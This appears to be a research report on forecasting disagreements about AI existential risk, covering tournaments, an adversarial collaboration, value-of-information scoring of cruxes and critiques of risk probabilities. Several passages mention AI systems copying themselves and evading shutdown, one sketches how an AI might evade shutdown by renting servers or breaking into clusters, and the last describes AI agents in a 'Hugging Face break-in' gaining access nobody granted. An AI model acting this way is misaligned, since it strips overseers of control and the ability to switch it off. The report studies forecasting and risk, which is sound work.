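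AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology talk past each other about whether to write scenarios of the future. AI 2027 asks Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and treats their lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. They reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only for someone who already holds the other view, since they think the distant future depends on choices that people haven't made yet. That is a reasonable ground for refusing to write a scenario, but a weaker one for refusing to give probabilities, which are meant for uncertain events.

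A person can also be unsure which of two consistent worldviews is true without mixing them or being inconsistent. Suppose somebody gives each a 50% chance, and expects strong AGI around 2030 if one is right and around 2075 if the other is. The average is about 2052, but planning for that year would be a mistake because neither view supports it. This person's forecast would differ from both sides' forecasts, and they might well support different policies.

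Narayanan and Kapoor's guide allows for another middle position. They write that their economic and safety arguments mostly don't overlap, so someone can coherently accept one set without the other. For example, a person could agree that AI will spread slowly through hospitals and law firms and still worry about losing control of a misaligned system inside an AI company, where AI is already doing much of the work.

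## Experiments with forecasters who disagree about AI risk

The five signers of the joint statement looked for common ground by drafting sentences together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried an approach that is easier to measure. Its researchers ask people who disagree about AI risk how likely various conditions are and what would follow from each, then calculate how much of the disagreement each condition explains.

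The experiments began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly short-term ones in politics and economics) and 89 experts. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

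In a survey after the tournament, participants gave the probability of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without this assumption to 1% with it, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high. The comparison is rough because the survey question didn't specify a cause of extinction, but it suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about what AGI would do, and much less about whether it was coming.

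### Eight weeks of arguing

The institute then tried again with fewer people and more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The collaboration ran in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved many of the concerned group.

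Participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with an opponent and had to summarize the other's view. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers chose 33 for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, then developed the most promising into questions that took about an hour.

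The skeptics' median risk forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to governments and the public starting to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement.

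| Possible explanation | Finding |
|---|---|
| The groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments or didn't understand them | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They had different worldviews that go beyond AI | Often connected to the disagreement |

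The evidence on whether the two sides understood each other comes from a survey at the end, in which each side listed the best arguments for both positions. The lists matched well. Both sides knew, for example, that skeptics think many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. One concerned participant wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive," meaning that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith's chain and the survival stories differ on the same point. Summarizing an argument shows only limited understanding, though, and some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

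### How to score a crux

A good crux is a question that is reasonably likely to resolve either way, and its answer has to affect the forecaster's estimate of the risk. One skeptic, whom the researchers call Eve, put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of AI-driven cyberattacks on a certain scale by 2030 at 15%. If the attacks happened, she would still put the risk at 3%. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, uses this as an example of a question with no value.

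*Value of information* measures how far someone expects the answer to a question to move their forecast. With D for the disaster and C for the crux, it is

P(C) × KL(P(D|C) ‖ P(D)) + P(not C) × KL(P(D|not C) ‖ P(D))

KL is the same divergence that Gao and colleagues used to compare language models. Here it measures the distance from an old probability p to a new one q:

KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

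Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. (Weighted by their probabilities, these must average 20%, by the formula at the start of this report.) The rise has a divergence of 0.018 and the fall has a divergence of 0.006. Weighting these divergences by 35% and 65% gives a value of about 0.0104.

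That number means little without a comparison to the best possible question, which is whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who gives it a 20% chance, learning the answer would be worth 0.2 × log 5 + 0.8 × log 1.25, or about 0.50. Alice's crux is therefore about 2% as informative as that answer.

A score of 2% is good in this study. The best question for the concerned group scored 2.4% for its median member, and the best one for the skeptics scored 1.2%. Using each participant's own best question instead raised the medians to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI.

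A skeptic whose forecasts are consistent can't expect to become much more worried later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%.

### The best crux and what it would change

A second score, *value of discrimination*, measures how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues invented a nearly ideal example. One person puts the risk of an AI disaster at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both think disaster is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but the first sees a 1% chance of such growth and the second sees a 44% chance. They accept the same if-then claims and disagree only about whether the growth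 will happen, so almost all of their disagreement will disappear when they find out in 2030.

None of the 33 questions came close to this. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The table shows the pair with the median score on this question among the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

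| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators conclude this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers gave the finding a compromise probability of 22.2%, between Blake's and Yael's. On their logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement then falls by 5.35%, which they convert into about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives a fall of about one point. The two groups worked for weeks to find this question, and it would be expected to remove about a twentieth of their disagreement. The reduction would most likely come from Yael becoming slightly less worried after nothing alarming happened.

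Even this small gain depends on whose probability for the crux we use. The expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points at Blake's 15%, but stays at 22.7 at Yael's 31.5%. A consistent person's future forecasts must average out to their present one. So if two people agree on how likely a crux is, and the same one of them will be more worried whatever happens, they can't expect resolving it to narrow their gap in percentage points. All the expected convergence here comes from Blake and Yael's disagreement about how likely the crux is.

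Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. The invented case shows that such a question could exist if they disagreed about whether something would happen soon. The small effect is therefore evidence that these people weren't mainly arguing about what AI would be like in 2030.

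The table below gives each group's median answers to three of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't fit the probability formula exactly.

| By 2030 | Group | Chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
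| | Skeptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If METR found the three abilities, the skeptics would become ten times as worried, but the concerned group would still be 25 times as worried as the skeptics. The concerned group's median would hardly change because its members disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. Most participants seem to have considered what they would infer from the news, not what the event would cause, so these figures can't show whether an event would make the world safer.

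Rohin Shah is one of the five researchers in the second question. The event in that question would change the concerned group's forecasts more than almost anything else, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. The event probably won't happen, and the concerned group would then become more worried, so the question is expected to push the two sides further apart. The skeptics' best question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat such a change as a sign that their peers have seen new evidence, though people could also simply be deferring to those peers.

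### What they disagreed about instead

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If that level of capability is taken as the condition, nearly all of the groups' disagreement is about the if-then claim. The signatories of the joint statement, by contrast, agreed on what strong AGI would mean and disagreed about when it would arrive.

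But where the groups disagree again depends on the wording. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the technology widely. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. If the condition were "AI displaces humans by 2100", the two groups would disagree sharply about whether it will be met, and researchers would have to ask them again whether they agree on what follows.

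The groups' forecasts look much closer when they cover a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a very large fall in human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

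These are also medians, so the columns don't add up. The concerned group's final forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For a wider range of outcomes by the same date, the ratio is less than five, but the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 27. The gap shrinks to 10 points only over the full thousand years.

I don't think the similar totals show much agreement. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, 600 times the skeptics' figure. People with such different dangers in mind would want different precautions. Still, many skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or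 25%.

Some of the disagreement wasn't about AI in particular. Skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave much more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas skeptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous. This explains the answers to the last question in the table of cruxes. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but only the concerned group thought it would matter. Proving another step of a long argument wouldn't sway skeptics who doubted that such arguments were any guide to the future.

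The wording of the questions also drew criticism. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought that extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction misleading. Another asked what evading shutdown "in the wild" meant. It might be enough for an AI to rent servers from several companies and restart whenever one copy is shut down, or the AI might have to break into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder. Because the wording is so vague, the question could resolve "yes" in 2030 without persuading skeptics.

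Few people changed their minds, but it would be unfair to call the project a failure for that reason. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Many better understood when each side was right. The AI forecasters couldn't run an experiment to find that out, since nearly all of their questions were about events years away.

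### Conditional trees

People may need a better way to find strong cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. An event could also depend on an earlier one, so the events formed a tree. For example, an interviewee might suppose that AI causes a serious accident by 2030, then say what would be most worth knowing by 2050 in that case.

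The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for someone to settle later. One asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will cause any of several large-scale harms to people's rights, such as stopping at least 5% of a country's voters from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their forecasts in response, and the researchers calculated each question's value of information. (One of the eight had a comparable record but not the official title.)

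McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best from the websites, about success in aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

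This is a real improvement, but the popular questions were easy to beat, because people write them about events they find interesting, not as clues about extinction. There were also only eight judges, who had to make quick guesses about unlikely events decades away. All the experts in the study were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so nobody can tell whether the groups valued different questions because of their training or their views. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions.

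The scores also measure how people *expect* to change their minds. A superforecaster who says a disaster would triple her forecast may have reasons to treat it as an isolated accident when it happens. Researchers can start checking these expectations in 2030, when the first questions resolve.

### Taking the arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong look for the roots of the dispute in long discussions of AI by well-known optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast, without questioning the guests themselves. A group of language models extracts each guest's conclusions and premises, including unstated ones, and sorts the premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then compare each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and look for premises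 that can't both be true. If settling one disagreement would make another disappear, only the first counts as a root.

On existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

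Causal claims, which are close to what this report calls mechanistic claims, make up the largest share of the dispute. Forecasts come second, and definitions make up a small share. By contrast, forecasts make up nearly half of the roots of disputes about jobs.

In one example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance.

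These percentages are less exact than they look. "Will abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?" counts as a forecast, but answering it also requires a causal claim about how safety measures work. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which is evidence that the extraction was accurate, but not that the later sorting of disagreements was. Guests on one podcast aren't typical of everyone who argues about AI, and the optimists and pessimists had no chance to correct each other.

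Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration, like their own study, found little moral conflict. But one of the institute's main findings does not clearly fit any of the five types: people can accept every step of a long argument as plausible and still disagree about how far to trust an argument of that length.

### Whether anyone should use these probabilities

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with a physical model, but nobody has such a model of AI and society. That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments in the tournament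 differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

A good track record also can't show whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart with a standard scoring rule would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks a thousandfold could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that citing a forecaster's guess of 10% doesn't provide one.

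Splitting the forecast into parts only partly answers this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on them, and many of the conditions are such milestones. Their objection applies most strongly to the probability of bad outcomes given powerful AI, where they note that forecasters in the tournament especially lacked quantitative models. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed about powerful AI but disagreed about this probability. Separating the claims therefore shows which estimate lacks good evidence, but doesn't provide that evidence.

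Conditional forecasts can be easier to check when the outcome is less remote than extinction. Researchers could ask how likely a government is to ban a type of AI within two years if METR reports that this type can evade shutdown. Such probabilities are often well above 1%, where scores better distinguish forecasters. By Narayanan and Kapoor's formula, a forecaster who never went below 10% would stand out after roughly ten thousand forecasts instead of a hundred million. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met, and if the skeptics are right that a condition has a 1% chance, about 99 in every 100 such forecasts would never be scored.

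The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say what they believe. Publishing numbers at least lets others see what a speaker assumes, even if experts and superforecasters both turn out to be wrong. I find this a convincing reason to publish forecasts, but a weaker reason to use 20% or 0.12% in a cost-benefit calculation.

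A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. They recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether such policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Answering that requires saying what each policy would do if AI is very dangerous and what it would do if it isn't. Policymakers need these if-then claims even if they refuse to estimate the probability of extinction.

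Another option is to report ignorance separately from chance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The *belief* that a star will come up is 1/6, and its *plausibility* is 4/6. A single figure between the two would not show how much of it was guesswork. Giving a range like this would also be a more honest way to report the risk of extinction, but if the range ran from 0.1% to 25%, policymakers would still have to decide which end to prepare for.

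### What has come due

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, but some earlier forecasts can already be scored. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public, so the results don't show which of the two groups to trust about 2100. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, which is a reason for them to expect powerful AI sooner but isn't evidence about what such AI would do.

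One of the 33 questions in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics' median probability was 20%, and the concerned group's was 10%. On any ordinary reading of the question, AI has now done this, solving the Navier–Stokes problem among others. Yet both groups had said that it would barely change their estimates of AI risk. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't.

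The question about METR's findings is still open. In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents gained access that nobody had given them, which is the kind of real-world demonstration the skeptics had asked for. But METR's account of the agents' motives doesn't establish that they could copy themselves, acquire resources and survive determined attempts to switch them off. The institute could learn a good deal before 2030 by asking the same 22 people whether the incident changed their forecasts and comparing their answers with those they gave in 2023.
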